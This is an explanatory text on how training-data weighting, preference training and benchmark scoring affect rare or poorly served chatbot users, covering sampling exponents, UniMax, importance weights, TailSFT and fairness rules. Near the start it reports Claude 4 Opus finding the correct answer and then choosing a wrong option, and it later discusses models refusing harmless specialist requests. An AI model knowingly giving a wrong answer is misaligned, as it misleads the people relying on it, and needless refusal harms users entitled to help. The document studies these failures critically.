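A parent might be helping a child with a multiple-choice question without realising that the worksheet has a misprint. The question comes from Zhang and colleagues' test. A cup full of water weighs 150 grams. After someone pours out two thirds of the water, it weighs 100 grams. How much does the empty cup weigh? The options are 25, 35, 45 and 55 grams.

The missing 50 grams are two thirds of the water, so all the water weighed 75 grams. The cup must weigh 150 − 75 = 75 grams, which is not one of the options. A useful answer would show the working and tell the parent that the worksheet is wrong.

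In answering a multiple-choice question about the weight of a cup, Claude 4 Opus worked out that the cup weighed 75 grams and noted that the question might contain a mistake. It then chose 45 grams as "a reasonable middle value among the choices". The model had found the correct answer but replaced it with the common response to a multiple-choice question, which is to pick an option.

It is easy to see how an average score could encourage this. Let $f$ be the share of questions with no correct option and $d$ the fraction of these that a more careful model would catch. Let $a$ be the fraction of sound questions that it would otherwise get right but would now wrongly call flawed. Its average score changes by

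$$\Delta = f d - (1-f)\,a$$

If one question in 1,000 has a misprint, and the careful model catches 90% of misprints but raises a false alarm on 1% of sound questions, the average falls by about 0.9 points. Training for the highest average would then teach the model to pick an option every time. If 5% of the questions had misprints, the same behaviour would raise the average by about 3.6 points, even though the model was no more skilled.

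A single average also gives the two kinds of mistake equal weight. A false alarm might make the parent recheck a sound question, but choosing 45 grams teaches the child something untrue, and the parent may have no way to notice.

### Harmless requests that look dangerous

Badhe and colleagues cite studies in which heavy instruction training made models refuse obscure but harmless requests. A likely reason is that safety training contains many harmful requests about subjects such as poisons and few legitimate ones from people who work with them, so the model learns to treat the subject itself as a warning sign.

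Overall refusal rates are a poor guide to how well a model serves specialists. Suppose toxicologists send 0.2% of all harmless requests, and a chatbot refuses 20% of theirs and 0.1% of everyone else's. It refuses only 0.14% of harmless requests overall, but a toxicologist who asks five questions a day can expect one refusal daily. Eliminating all the toxicologists' refusals would lower the overall rate by just 0.04 percentage points.

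Ordinary exam questions can also trigger safety filters, as some did in Anthropic's multilingual tests. Refusing may still be right if the model can't tell a toxicologist from a poisoner and the possible harm is large enough. That is a reason to weigh the harm of refusing a legitimate request against the harm of answering a dangerous one, rather than compare how often each kind of request occurs.

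### How a majority preference becomes the only answer

Preference training can make a chatbot's answers less varied even when the people who rate them disagree. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a formal style of letter and 40% prefer a plain one. A reward model usually turns such comparisons into scores so that the difference in reward equals the logarithm of the odds:

$$R_{\text{formal}} - R_{\text{plain}} = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

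The formula for RL in the first section then gives the ideal result of training. If the base model writes both styles equally often and the penalty for moving away from the base model, $\beta$, is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a formal letter by $e^{0.41/0.1}$, or about 58, so the chatbot will write formally about 98% of the time. With a penalty ten times as strong, it would write formally 60% of the time, matching the raters' preferences.

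The review calls this effect preference collapse. Here it affects a large minority, since 40% of people want a plain letter but only about 2% of letters are plain. These people can still ask for a plain letter, and a model that follows instructions well should write one. The effect mainly hurts people who don't know they have to ask, or who find their preference hard to describe.

The range of opinions that models express can narrow in a similar way. Badhe and colleagues cite research in which models trained on human feedback shifted towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. Post-training also made models worse at varying their choices in the random-choice experiment described earlier. Some of this loss of variety is desirable, because a base model's variety includes mistakes and nonsense, and a medical question should not get a different answer each time.

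### Dialect, spelling and the form of an answer

Some people ask common questions in an uncommon way. The review describes a test of this, ReDial, which rewrote reasoning problems in African American Vernacular English while keeping their logic the same. Models often failed on problems that they solved reliably in standard English. A lack of reasoning ability can't explain the difference, but either scarce pretraining text in the dialect or post-training on standard English could.

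Another study in the review compared messages in Indian languages written in native scripts and in Latin letters. Models performed worse with Latin letters, even when they seemed to have understood what the user wanted. This suggests part of the problem is in choosing the response, which post-training shapes heavily, and not only in understanding the message.

The same method can test how well models serve people with limited English. A tester could rewrite 100 questions with mistakes learners typically make, have fluent speakers confirm that the meaning is still clear, and compare the model's answers to the two versions. A difference would show that the model was reacting to the errors themselves, for example by giving simpler or less complete answers.

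For many people with disabilities, the format of the answer matters more than that of the question. A screen-reader user, for example, may want prose with no tables or bullet points. When Zhang and colleagues asked the open model GPT-OSS-120B to describe 23 high-protein foods and strictly avoid bullet points, it produced a numbered list. Sighted testers can skim past the numbers, so blind users need to help judge whether an answer is usable.

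## How can training data be reweighted toward rare needs?

A developer can give rare requests more influence by sampling them more often, by increasing their effect on each training step, or by adding new examples. Moderate rebalancing can help rare users a lot with little harm to everyone else, and a simple calculation suggests it can even improve the frequency-weighted average. Rebalancing works less well when the log has only a few distinct examples of a need, because weighting them more heavily adds no new information.

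### The best split of a fixed number of examples

Suppose a developer can afford $n$ training examples and wants the lowest frequency-weighted error. Requests of kind $k$ make up a share $p_k$ of all requests and get $n_k$ of the examples. If the error on each kind falls as a power of the number of examples it gets, the average error is

$$E = \sum_k p_k \, n_k^{-b}$$

where $b$ describes how quickly more examples help. With $b = 0.5$, four times as many examples halve the error.

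One more example of kind $k$ lowers $E$ by about $b\,p_k\,n_k^{-(1+b)}$. At the best split, this gain is the same for every kind, since otherwise the developer could lower the average by swapping an example with a small gain for one with a larger gain. Setting the gains equal gives

$$n_k \propto p_k^{1/(1+b)}$$

Because the power is below 1, the best training set spreads examples more evenly across kinds of request than the usage log does. If one kind of request is 100 times as common as another and $b$ is 0.5, it should get only about 22 times as many examples.

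This power is an example of a sampling exponent, the power to which a developer raises each group's share before sampling. An exponent of 1 leaves each group's share as it is in the log, and an exponent of 0 gives every group the same share. The table shows how an exponent of $b = 0.5$ divides 100,000 examples among three kinds of request that make up 90%, 9% and 1% of the log.

| Sampling exponent | Examples of the 1% kind | Error on the 90% kind | Error on the 9% kind | Error on the 1% kind | Weighted average error |
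|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the log's shares) | 1,000 | 0.0033 | 0.0105 | 0.0316 | 0.00426 |
| 2/3 (the best split) | 3,900 | 0.0036 | 0.0077 | 0.0159 | 0.00405 |
| 0.5 | 7,400 | 0.0038 | 0.0067 | 0.0116 | 0.00411 |
| 0.3 | 14,700 | 0.0042 | 0.0059 | 0.0082 | 0.00439 |
| 0 (equal shares) | 33,300 | 0.0055 | 0.0055 | 0.0055 | 0.00548 |

Compared with copying the log, the best split halves the error on the rarest requests and lowers the average error by 5%. A developer who cared only about the average would therefore still want to oversample rare requests. The average also changes slowly around its lowest point. An exponent of 0.3 cuts the error on the rarest requests by about three quarters and raises the average by only 3% compared with copying the log. Equal shares raise the average by 28%.

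#### Difficulty and transfer

The calculation assumes that all kinds of request are equally hard and that examples of one kind don't help with another. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, derive a more general version in which the error on kind $k$ is

$$\sigma_k^2 \, n_k^{-b} + \tau_k^2 \, n^{-q} + \delta_k$$

The first term falls with examples of kind $k$, and $\sigma_k^2$ is large if the model needs many of them. The second falls with the total number of examples of any kind, so it represents transfer. The third is error that no amount of this training removes. The best split becomes

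$$n_k \propto (p_k \, \sigma_k^2)^{1/(1+b)}$$

The rarest requests in the table should get about 9,400 examples instead of 3,900 if their $\sigma_k^2$ were four times as large as that of the others. If it were a quarter as large, because the model could learn most of what these requests require from other requests, they should get about 1,600. That is still more than the 1,000 they would get in proportion to their share.

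The transfer term depends only on the total, so it drops out of the answer. Treating transfer this way would be accurate for a skill the model learns equally well from any request, such as stopping when an answer is complete. Transfer between languages is less even. English training gave French speakers most of the benefit of training in their own language, but gave Swahili speakers only about half.

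The last term matters for abilities the model did not gain in pretraining. If most of a chatbot's error in Quechua comes from words the base model never learned, giving Quechua a larger share of the post-training data will barely reduce that error.

#### How far to flatten

The best exponent depends on $b$, which a developer has to estimate. Rolf and colleagues fitted curves to five datasets, including photographs, skin lesions and book reviews, and found values of $b$ from about 0.02 to 0.54. These correspond to sampling exponents from about 0.98 down to 0.65. Near 0.98, matching the log's proportions is almost ideal for average performance, because extra examples hardly help any group. None of the experiments used a language model. The formula also assumes that $b$ is the same for every group, but it often differed between them.

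Estimating the curves from a small sample is also unreliable. Rolf and colleagues used 5,000 book reviews to plan a collection of 40,000 that would keep the error low for each of two genres. They repeated this ten times with different starting samples, and one genre's recommended share ranged from almost nothing to 82%. However, the average error in their experiments was similar across a wide range of splits, as it is in the table, though the errors of individual groups varied considerably. A developer can therefore flatten the log without knowing the ideal exponent.

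The formula also requires an accurate $p_k$, and the log underrepresents the needs of people who stay away from the product. Raising the log's shares to a power partly corrects this, but it makes no distinction between a group that is rare in the log because its members gave up on the product and a group that is truly small.

### Sampling exponents in multilingual training

Sampling exponents became standard in training multilingual models, where English would otherwise take up most of the data. *Cross-lingual Language Model Pretraining* (2019) used an exponent of 0.5 for its XLM model. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google used 0.7 for its multilingual BERT model and 0.3 for mT5.

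*Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild* (2019) measured the trade-off with a single model that translated between English and 102 other languages. The table gives the model's average BLEU scores (higher is better) for translation from English. The last row gives the scores of separate models, each trained on one language pair.

| Sampling exponent | 25 languages with the most data | 52 languages in between | 25 languages with the least data |
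|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.6 | 15.1 | 6.2 |
| 0.2 | 28.0 | 16.9 | 12.8 |
| 0.01 (almost equal shares) | 27.2 | 16.8 | 12.9 |
| Separate models | 29.3 | 17.5 | 11.7 |

Lowering the exponent from 1 to 0.2 doubled the scores of the languages with the least data and lowered the scores of those with the most data by 0.6 points. Flattening further, to almost equal shares, raised the scores of the languages with the least data by only another 0.1 points and reduced those of the languages with the most data by another 0.8. As in the calculation above, most of the benefit came from partial flattening.

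With an exponent of 1, which leaves each language's share of the data unchanged, as raw logs would, the 25 smallest languages did far worse in the shared model than in models of their own. With 0.2, they did slightly better in the shared model. Sharing a model could therefore hurt or help a rare language, depending on how often training included it.

Developers don't always choose their exponents on such evidence. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), which introduced the widely used model XLM-R, found that higher exponents favoured languages with a lot of data and lower ones favoured the rest. It gave XLM-R's own exponent as 0.3, but *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models* (2022) reports that the real value was 0.7. Anyone who chose 0.3 to follow XLM-R therefore flattened the data much more than its developers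 had.

An exponent of 0.3 is still in use. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) applied it to sets of 12, 50 and 200 languages, and English's share fell from 19.4% to 9.9% and then to 5.7%. With a fixed exponent, a common language's share therefore shrinks as a developer adds rare ones.

Some teams have decided that oversampling rare data does too much harm elsewhere. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) reports trying exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 in pretraining a small multilingual model. Oversampling helped languages with little data but substantially worsened results in those with a lot. The team had good measurements of both effects and dropped oversampling because it cared more about the languages with a lot of data.

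All of these results come from pretraining or from models built only to translate, and the shares are of available text rather than users' requests. The same formula works on a usage log, but the right exponent for post-training could differ, since post-training often needs far fewer examples to bring out an ability.

### How many times can a model reuse an example?

A sampling exponent can require more examples of a group than exist. In the web collection mC4, English has over 92,000 times as much text as Yoruba. An exponent of 0.3 reduces the ratio in training to about 31 to 1, so the model trains on each Yoruba page roughly 3,000 times as often as each English page. Chung and colleagues calculate that, in a training run the size of mT5's, the model would train on the smallest languages' text more than 100 times.

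This much repetition leads to overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples instead of learning from them. When Chung and colleagues oversampled Yoruba heavily, their largest model clearly overfitted and their smallest showed no obvious sign of it. In a longer run, the smallest model overfitted too. Tests on small models or in short runs can therefore make an exponent look safer than it is. Repetition may also harm performance beyond the rare language. Chung and colleagues cite research in which repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times was as harmful as halving the model's size.

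UniMax limits how many times a model can train on each text and divides the rest of the training budget as evenly as possible. Suppose a developer has 90,000, 9,000 and 1,000 examples of three kinds of request, wants to train on 60,000 in total, counting repeats, and allows each example to be used up to four times. The rarest kind would get 4,000 of the 60,000, and the other two would get 28,000 each.

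1. An even split would give each kind 20,000. The rarest kind can supply only 4 × 1,000 = 4,000, so it gets 4,000.
2. The remaining 56,000 would give the other two kinds 28,000 each. The middle kind can supply up to 36,000, so it gets 28,000.
3. The most common kind gets the last 28,000.

UniMax beat sampling with the usual exponents on a question-answering test in nine languages, at every model size that Chung and colleagues tried. UniMax limits how often data is repeated, whereas the caps at OpenAI and Meta limited how much any one organisation or character could contribute.

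For a large chatbot company, repetition is a problem only for very rare needs. In a log of ten million requests, a kind of request with a 1% share has 100,000 distinct examples, far more than any row of the first table requires, while a need that occurs once in a million requests has ten.

#### Oversampling mistakes

Rare groups often contain a higher proportion of bad data, and oversampling multiplies it. Chung and colleagues cite an audit of mC4 which found that only 40% of the documents labelled as Marathi were well-formed Marathi, while 50% were in other languages and 10% were not language. Tripling the weight of the documents labelled as Marathi would also have tripled the weight of the mislabelled and non-language text.

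When Chung and colleagues removed documents whose language label was uncertain, they lost 6% of the whole collection but 86% of the documents labelled as Welsh and 84% of those labelled as Luxembourgish. Some of the removed documents may have been real Welsh and Luxembourgish that the software failed to recognise. A small error rate on common languages can put a lot of wrongly labelled text into a rare one. If software mistook 0.1% of ten million English messages for Welsh, it would add 10,000 English messages to a Welsh group that might hold only 5,000 real ones.

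### Weighting examples instead of resampling them

A developer can also use each example once and multiply its effect on the model. The multiplier, called an importance weight, is the target share for the example's group divided by that group's share of the data. If rare requests make up 1% of the examples and the developer wants them to count for half, each one gets a weight of 50.

The price is noise, because a few examples now determine much of the result. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size:

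$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would produce an equally noisy average. If ten of 1,000 examples are rare, a developer can make them count for half the total by giving each a weight of 50 and each common example a weight of about 0.505. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 25,250, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 25,250, or about 40.

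| Share of training given to the ten rare examples | Weight of each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (no change) | 1 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 5 | about 860 |
| 10% | 10 | about 550 |
| 50% | 50 | about 40 |

Mild weights reduce the effective sample only slightly. An exponent of 2/3 would raise these rare examples from 1% to about 4.5% of the total training weight and shrink the effective sample by roughly a tenth. Raising them to half of the total weight would shrink it by 96%. If one of the ten examples contained a mistake, it would then supply 5% of the training signal.

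Rolf and colleagues prove that the least noisy weights depend on how much the model's errors vary within each group, not on how rare the group is. If a developer uses other weights, a different split of examples between groups, combined with the least noisy weights, would aim at the same target with less noise. If errors vary equally in every group, the best weights are equal, and the split alone determines how much each group counts. In their experiments, importance weighting helped most when a group had very few examples, but it helped less than collecting a better-balanced set. On two of the five datasets it made little difference, and on book reviews it increased the error. A developer who can choose which requests to take from a large log should therefore change the sample and keep large weights for cases where no more examples exist.

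### Grouping requests by similarity

Both exponents and weights require the developer to say which group a request belongs to. Language labels are mostly available, but a log has no ready-made label for people asking about probate law. A clustering program like the one Meta used can form groups automatically. The developer can then draw equally from each cluster or raise the clusters' shares to a power.

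When training examples are sampled equally from clusters of requests, the number of clusters affects which needs count as rare. Suppose a log contains 9,000 requests for help with cover letters and 1,000 about legal matters, ten of them about probate. With two clusters, legal questions get half of the training examples, but probate gets only 0.5%. With 100 clusters, probate might get its own cluster and 1% of the examples. But cover letters might also split into 60 clusters, one for each profession, and take up 60% of the training set even though nobody chose to favour them.

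Equal sampling also gives a cluster of automated spam as much weight as a cluster of real questions, so someone has to check the clusters first. Some rare needs, such as a blind programmer's need for answers that work with a screen reader, will probably never form a cluster.

Other methods adjust the groups' shares during training. *R&B* (2025) regroups the data and then updates the shares according to how the model is learning. In one long run, the shares moved toward the test set's mix of subjects but never matched it. If the test set had copied the log, the shares would therefore have moved back toward common requests. All the mixing methods that *R&B* compared reached similar performance after enough training, though its own reached it faster.

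*Online Language Adaptive Sampling for Better Distributed Cross-lingual Gains* (2026) used two methods to set language weights during training. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, both oversampled roughly the same five languages, all of which except Malay had little digital text. For XLM-R, they also favoured languages with a moderate amount of text, such as Hebrew. The languages that need extra training evidently differ from model to model, so weighting them only by dataset size, with a fixed exponent, will give some too much training and others too little.

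### Choosing examples by difficulty

Developers often select prompts that are hard for the current model. This can favour rare needs, because models tend to be worse at meeting them, but a hard prompt does not always reflect a rare need.

In Meta's work on its AI characters, Nie and colleagues found that low reward-model scores are an unreliable way to choose difficult prompts. A reward model learns to compare answers to the same prompt, so its scores for different prompts aren't on a common scale. Long conversations got lower scores whatever the quality of the answers, so selecting prompts by low scores gave role-play and romance four times their normal share. Reweighting this way would have favored uses that involve long chats, whether or not the model was weak at them.

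Meta instead favoured prompts for which the model's answers received widely varying scores. This suits reinforcement learning, which works by comparing several answers to the same prompt. If all the answers are equally good or equally bad, the model has nothing to learn from the comparison. For a task that is either right or wrong, with a success rate of $s$, the chance that five answers include at least one success and one failure is

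$$1 - s^5 - (1-s)^5$$

If a prompt is kept for training only when five attempts at it include both a success and a failure, its chance of being kept is 94% when the model succeeds half the time and about 5% when it succeeds once in 100 tries. Choosing prompts this way therefore finds half-learned skills and skips those at which the model nearly always fails. If the model almost never answers questions about Swahili inheritance law correctly, they will drop out of the training set, as will questions it always answers correctly. The model first needs worked examples or easier versions of the questions it fails.

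#### TailSFT

*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) presents a supervised fine-tuning method of the same name. The name is misleading for this subject because "tail" refers to text that the model still fits poorly, regardless of who might have asked for it. Before training, the method records the model's error on every example. At each step, it checks how far the error on each example in the batch has fallen since the start, skips the examples with the largest falls, and trains on the rest.

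TailSFT is meant to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes produces. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps raising the probability of answers the model already gives readily, which can make other good answers less likely. Malladi and colleagues tested TailSFT on Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in 18 combinations of training data and test. In 15 of them, it raised how often at least one of 16 answers was right. The largest rise was from 24% to 41%, on a programming test. Accuracy on a single answer rose in some cases and fell in others.

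TailSFT's benefit to single answers appeared after reinforcement learning. In all five comparisons, models that had started with TailSFT then scored 1.2 to 3.9 percentage points higher on single answers than ordinary models given the same reinforcement learning. In programming, they had scored lower before that stage, so a developer who chose between the fine-tuned models by their first answers would have rejected the ones that later did better.

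All of these tests were in mathematics and programming, so they don't show what TailSFT does for rare users. It could help them by preserving unusual answers that the base model can already give, but it could also hurt them. Suppose a training set has 9,900 English examples and 100 Welsh ones. If the model starts out poor at Welsh and improves quickly, its error will fall most on the Welsh examples, and TailSFT will skip them while the model's Welsh is still much worse than its English. A developer could prevent this by filtering each language separately.

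### Making data for needs the log lacks

When the log has few or no examples of a need, the developer has to get more. People can write them, or a language model can generate them.

The developers of Tülu 3, the open model from the first section, gathered data in both ways. According to *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025), they started with existing collections, including real requests from WildChat. They then identified gaps in instruction following, mathematics, coding and safety, and had GPT-4o write prompts to fill them. To vary these prompts, they had GPT-4o write as different invented people. A hydrologist and a baker, for example, would ask for different calculations even if both needed the same arithmetic.

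The finished set contained 940,000 examples, about 95% of them in English. Generating data fills only the gaps developers look for, and this team looked for gaps in skills rather than languages.

#### Restoring what a filter removed

Djuhera and colleagues also ran a small experiment on refilling a gap they had created in training data. They took about 100,000 examples from Tülu 3's data and another 100,000 from a second open set, SmolTalk, and kept the roughly 80,000 that an automatic judge rated best. This cut requests for information to 12% of the data, from 25% and 20% in the two sources. The filter had no rule against such requests, but they met its standard less often than other examples did.

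They then relaxed the standard for the task types that had shrunk and added back about 3,000 examples. The table compares Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and the much smaller SmolLM2 after training on each version.

| Test | Llama 3.1, best-rated examples only | Llama 3.1, with 3,000 restored | SmolLM2, best-rated examples only | SmolLM2, with 3,000 restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 66.6 | 69.5 | 44.7 | 43.0 |
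| Programming | 48.8 | 51.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Following instructions | 64.4 | 63.9 | 49.2 | 52.5 |
| Average of 14 tests | 48.3 | 48.6 | 33.9 | 34.2 |

Restoring less than 4% of the data raised both models' averages slightly, but the models improved on different tests. Llama's gain on the programming test amounts to only four more problems solved out of 164. The clearer lesson is that a company that keeps only its best-rated examples can unintentionally reduce whole kinds of request, and it will notice only if it counts the examples of each kind before and after filtering.

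#### When a small set is enough

Targeted data has worked best where the model probably had most of the ability already, as with the Swahili mathematics problems, Meta's Hindi corrections and MiniMax's repetition exercises. None of these cases required the developer to match the volume of common requests.

Small training sets cannot make up for missing knowledge. A developer who wants a chatbot to advise on land inheritance in Nigeria needs examples that contain the relevant law, and someone who can tell whether those examples are correct.

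Generated data makes this harder because its errors repeat. If 50 lawyers each write 60 examples, one lawyer's misunderstanding affects 60 of them. If a single language model writes all 3,000 and has the rule wrong, all 3,000 may contain the same mistake, and training on more of them will reinforce it. Models are most likely to be wrong about the subjects that the log and the web cover least. The mathematics problem about a traveller who brings Ceylon tea to Sri Lanka is a mild example.

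A specialist can estimate the error rate by checking a random sample. If they find no mistakes in 100 examples, the true rate is probably below 3%. In a set of 3,000, that could still mean up to 90 bad examples, which may be acceptable for recipes but not for drug doses. The specialist should also judge whether the requests resemble what people ask, since a model prompted to write as a Nigerian farmer may generate only questions that fit how its training text portrays such farmers.

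### Has anyone compared the log's shares with rebalanced ones?

The most useful evidence would come from post-training the same base model twice, once on prompts in the same proportions as a real usage log and once on a rebalanced set, and then testing both models on rare needs. A search found no public comparison of this kind. Large companies could easily run one and may have done so privately.

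The closest result comes from *ACLArena* (2026), which trained a model on several agent tasks, including search and e-commerce. Sampling all tasks equally often made training more stable and gave better results on average than sampling each task in proportion to its available data. But the amount of data for each task reflected how much the researchers had collected, not how often users asked for that task.

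*PRISM* (2026) made a similar comparison for reinforcement learning, using either equal or unequal numbers of prompts from each subject. Results in mathematics and programming were about the same. In science, some models did better with equal numbers and one did slightly better with unequal numbers. The equal version also varied the wording of the science prompts, and *PRISM* attributes most of the improvement in science to that variation.

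Adding training examples from a subject doesn't always improve a model's performance in it. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes adding extra prompts from one subject at a time when training the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and reports that extra programming prompts lowered its programming scores. What the model learns at this stage depends on how much the two answers in a pair differ, so a subject can have many prompts and still teach the model little if the paired answers are too similar.

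The same team limited real requests from WildChat to 35% of the prompts. They give their reason in a footnote: "If you read Wildchat prompts for a month, you would too." This is a rare public example of developers deliberately limiting how much a usage log shapes the training data, but the team doesn't report how the limit affected the model.

#### A large test with no winner

In *DataFlex-RL*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested reweighting in reinforcement learning. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on equal numbers of mathematics, logic and science prompts, and tried eight ways of selecting or reweighting its answers and three ways of adjusting the mix of subjects during training. They ran every version 12 times with different random choices.

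Ordinary training raised the average score by 7.8 points, and none of the 11 methods reliably improved on that. The eight selection and reweighting methods scored between 0.9 points below ordinary training and 0.1 above it. The three adjustable mixes scored 0.2 to 0.6 points above a fixed equal mix, a difference that could be due to chance. The one that gave more weight to whichever subject the model was doing worst in gained 0.5 points, with a margin of error that just included zero.

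One method led after three runs but scored below ordinary training after 12. Liang and colleagues also ran two sets of controls, both with equal shares and no special treatment. The averages of the two sets differed by 0.8 points, more than any adjustable mix gained. Many published improvements from clever reweighting rest on fewer runs and may be no larger than that difference.

The experiment started from balanced data, so it doesn't show that rebalancing a log is useless. Its three subjects were also all large, with 5,000 prompts each, so an average over them would be a poor way to detect a benefit that falls mainly on rare requests. In the first table of this section, moving from the log's shares to the best split changes the average by only 5% but halves the error on the rarest requests.

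Even which version came out best depended on the tests used. Liang and colleagues ranked nine versions of a related model by their average score across all three subjects, and again by a set of six tests, five in mathematics and none in logic. Versions that ranked high on one list tended to rank low on the other. One method near the top of the mathematics-heavy ranking had the best logic score and the worst science score.

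## Should training put the worst-served group first?

Training a general chatbot purely for its worst-served group is hard to justify, because a group that the model can't learn to serve could absorb most of the effort. A milder rule that gives badly served users extra weight or guarantees them a minimum is easier to justify. Researchers have tested such rules mostly on small models and simulated users, so nobody outside the large companies knows how well they would work in a commercial chatbot.

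The choice of rule depends partly on values. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that weighting people by population, weighting groups equally and protecting the worst off "encode different normative priorities".

### Four ways to count rare needs

#### Maximise total benefit

On this view, a gain of a given size is worth the same whoever receives it. If people had to choose a chatbot before they knew which language they would speak or what they would need, the one with the highest average quality would give each of them the best expected result. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) starts from total welfare and cites a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi in support. The theorem shows that if a society's preferences meet the usual conditions of rational choice, and the society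 is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, then its preferences must be a weighted sum of its members' preferences.

Maximising total benefit can give a different answer from frequency weighting. Suppose 95 of 100 people slightly prefer answers with tables and gain 1 point each. The other five use screen readers and lose 40 points each. Tables would win a vote by 95 to 5 but lower total benefit by 105 points. Ordinary preference training works more like the vote, according to Wojtowicz and colleagues. Under their assumptions, it affects people as if the chatbot answered each request by picking a rater at random and following that rater's choice. If raters choose consistently, a strong preference counts no more than a weak one.

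#### Give priority to the worst served

Someone whose answers score 40 out of 100 may be unable to use a chatbot at all, while someone at 90 may not notice two extra points. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, express this priority in a formula for deciding whose preferences to collect. Leaving out a small constant, it is

$$J = \sum_i w_i \, h(u_i), \qquad h(u) = \frac{u^{\rho}}{\rho} \quad (\text{or } \ln u \text{ when } \rho = 0)$$

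where $u_i$ is how well the training data represent person $i$ and $w_i$ is any special weight that person has. With $\rho = 1$ the formula is a weighted average. Lower values make gains for badly served people count for more. Very negative values lead to maximin, the rule of making the worst result as good as possible, which *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) describes as giving the worst-off group infinite weight.

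Some researchers favour maximin for AI systems. According to *Decoding the Diversity* (2024), a review of AI research on Indian languages, Choudhury and Deshpande argued in 2021 that developers should use explicit principles of fairness to choose between multilingual models, and they emphasised how well each model performs in its weakest language.

#### Guarantee everyone a minimum

A third view is that everyone should have enough, even if some have more. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) defends this view for machine learning in general. It objects to "levelling down", making groups equal by serving the better-off group worse, and proposes minimum acceptable rates instead. A chatbot company could require, for example, that at least 80% of answers about voting be complete in every language it supports. Of the six models in the Institute for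 Strategic Dialogue's election study, only GPT-5.5 would have met this minimum in both English and Spanish.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that maximising total benefit subject to a minimum, or floor, for each person gives the same result as maximising a weighted total in which person $n$ has weight $w_n + \eta_n$. The extra weight $\eta_n$ is positive only for people who would otherwise fall below their floor. The weights therefore depend on how well the model serves people, not directly on how often they write to it.

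Someone has to choose the floor, and *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) points out that under this rule the smallest gain below the floor outweighs the largest gain above it. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) explains that group averages can also hide failures. Suppose the floor is 50. In one group, 95% of people score 51 and 5% score 10, so the average is about 49. In another, 95% score 49 and 5% score 90, so the average is about 51. A test of averages passes the second group, although 95% of its members are below the floor.

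#### Weigh stakes and alternatives

A wrong answer about a drug dose usually does more harm than a dull poem, so a developer could weight requests by how much the user stands to lose. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026), a paper on who should have authority over decisions that affect others, discusses this idea without fully endorsing it. It warns that maximising total benefit can concentrate harm on a minority with a lot at stake. Weighting by stakes shows that these people are exposed to harm, but the paper adds that whether they have rights or deserve compensation can't be determined by a number.

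On this view, it also matters whether the user can get help elsewhere. A search found no training method that takes this into account. Suppose a chatbot's answers about medicines score 80 for someone who could phone a pharmacist and get advice that scores 75. For someone else, the answers score 60 and the only other source scores 20. The chatbot adds 5 points for the first person and 40 for the second. If its scores dropped by 20 points for both, the first could switch to the pharmacist and lose only 5, provided they noticed the drop. The second would lose all 20 and probably keep using the chatbot, so a company that tracked only who leaves would miss the harm.

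Stakes are hard to verify, and people can exaggerate them. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that such exaggeration cannot affect a vote on each request, because the vote counts only which answer each person prefers. However, the vote does not record how strongly they prefer it, which a stakes-based rule needs to take into account.

#### One update under all four views

The model update in the earlier example raises quality on common requests from 90 to 92 and lowers it on rare ones, which are 5% of the total, from 60 to 40. The two priority rows use Ding and colleagues' formula, with quality converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Their scores are negative, and scores closer to zero are better.

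| Rule | Before | After | Release the update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total benefit | 88.5 | 89.4 | Yes |
| Mild priority ($\rho = 0$) | −0.1256 | −0.1250 | Yes, narrowly |
| Stronger priority ($\rho = -1$) | −1.139 | −1.158 | No |
| Worst-served kind only | 60 | 40 | No |
| Minimum of 50 for each kind | Met | Not met | No |
| Rare requests count double because of their stakes | 87.1 | 87.0 | No, narrowly |

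A developer who cares somewhat more about badly served users might still release the update, so the strength of the priority matters. On the stakes view, the update does net harm if an average rare request matters more than 1.9 times as much as a common one.

### How worst-group training works

General progress doesn't necessarily narrow the gaps between groups. Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, compared 13 model variants on 11 datasets and found that better overall performance did not necessarily mean greater fairness across languages. Worst-group training targets the weakest group directly. If $L_g$ is the model's average error, or loss, on group $g$, the goal is

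$$\min_{\text{model}} \; \max_{g} \; L_g$$

This formula doesn't include the groups' shares of the log, so a group with 0.1% of requests determines the result if its loss is the highest.

In practice, training shifts weight gradually. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, give each group a weight $\alpha_g$ and repeatedly update it. In simplified form, the update is

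$$\alpha_g \leftarrow \frac{\alpha_g \, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_j \alpha_j \, e^{\eta L_j}}$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed. Suppose two groups start with half the weight each, their losses are 0.4 and 0.8, and $\eta$ is 0.5. After one update, the second group has 55% of the weight. After ten it has 88%, if the losses haven't changed. Normally its loss falls as the model trains on it more, and once that loss drops below the first group's, weight starts to move back.

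Their full method draws examples in proportion to each group's size and then corrects for size. A group with 1% of the data comes up in about 1% of steps, but each of its examples counts 100 times as much. A tiny group's few examples can therefore have a large and noisy effect, as with the importance weights described earlier.

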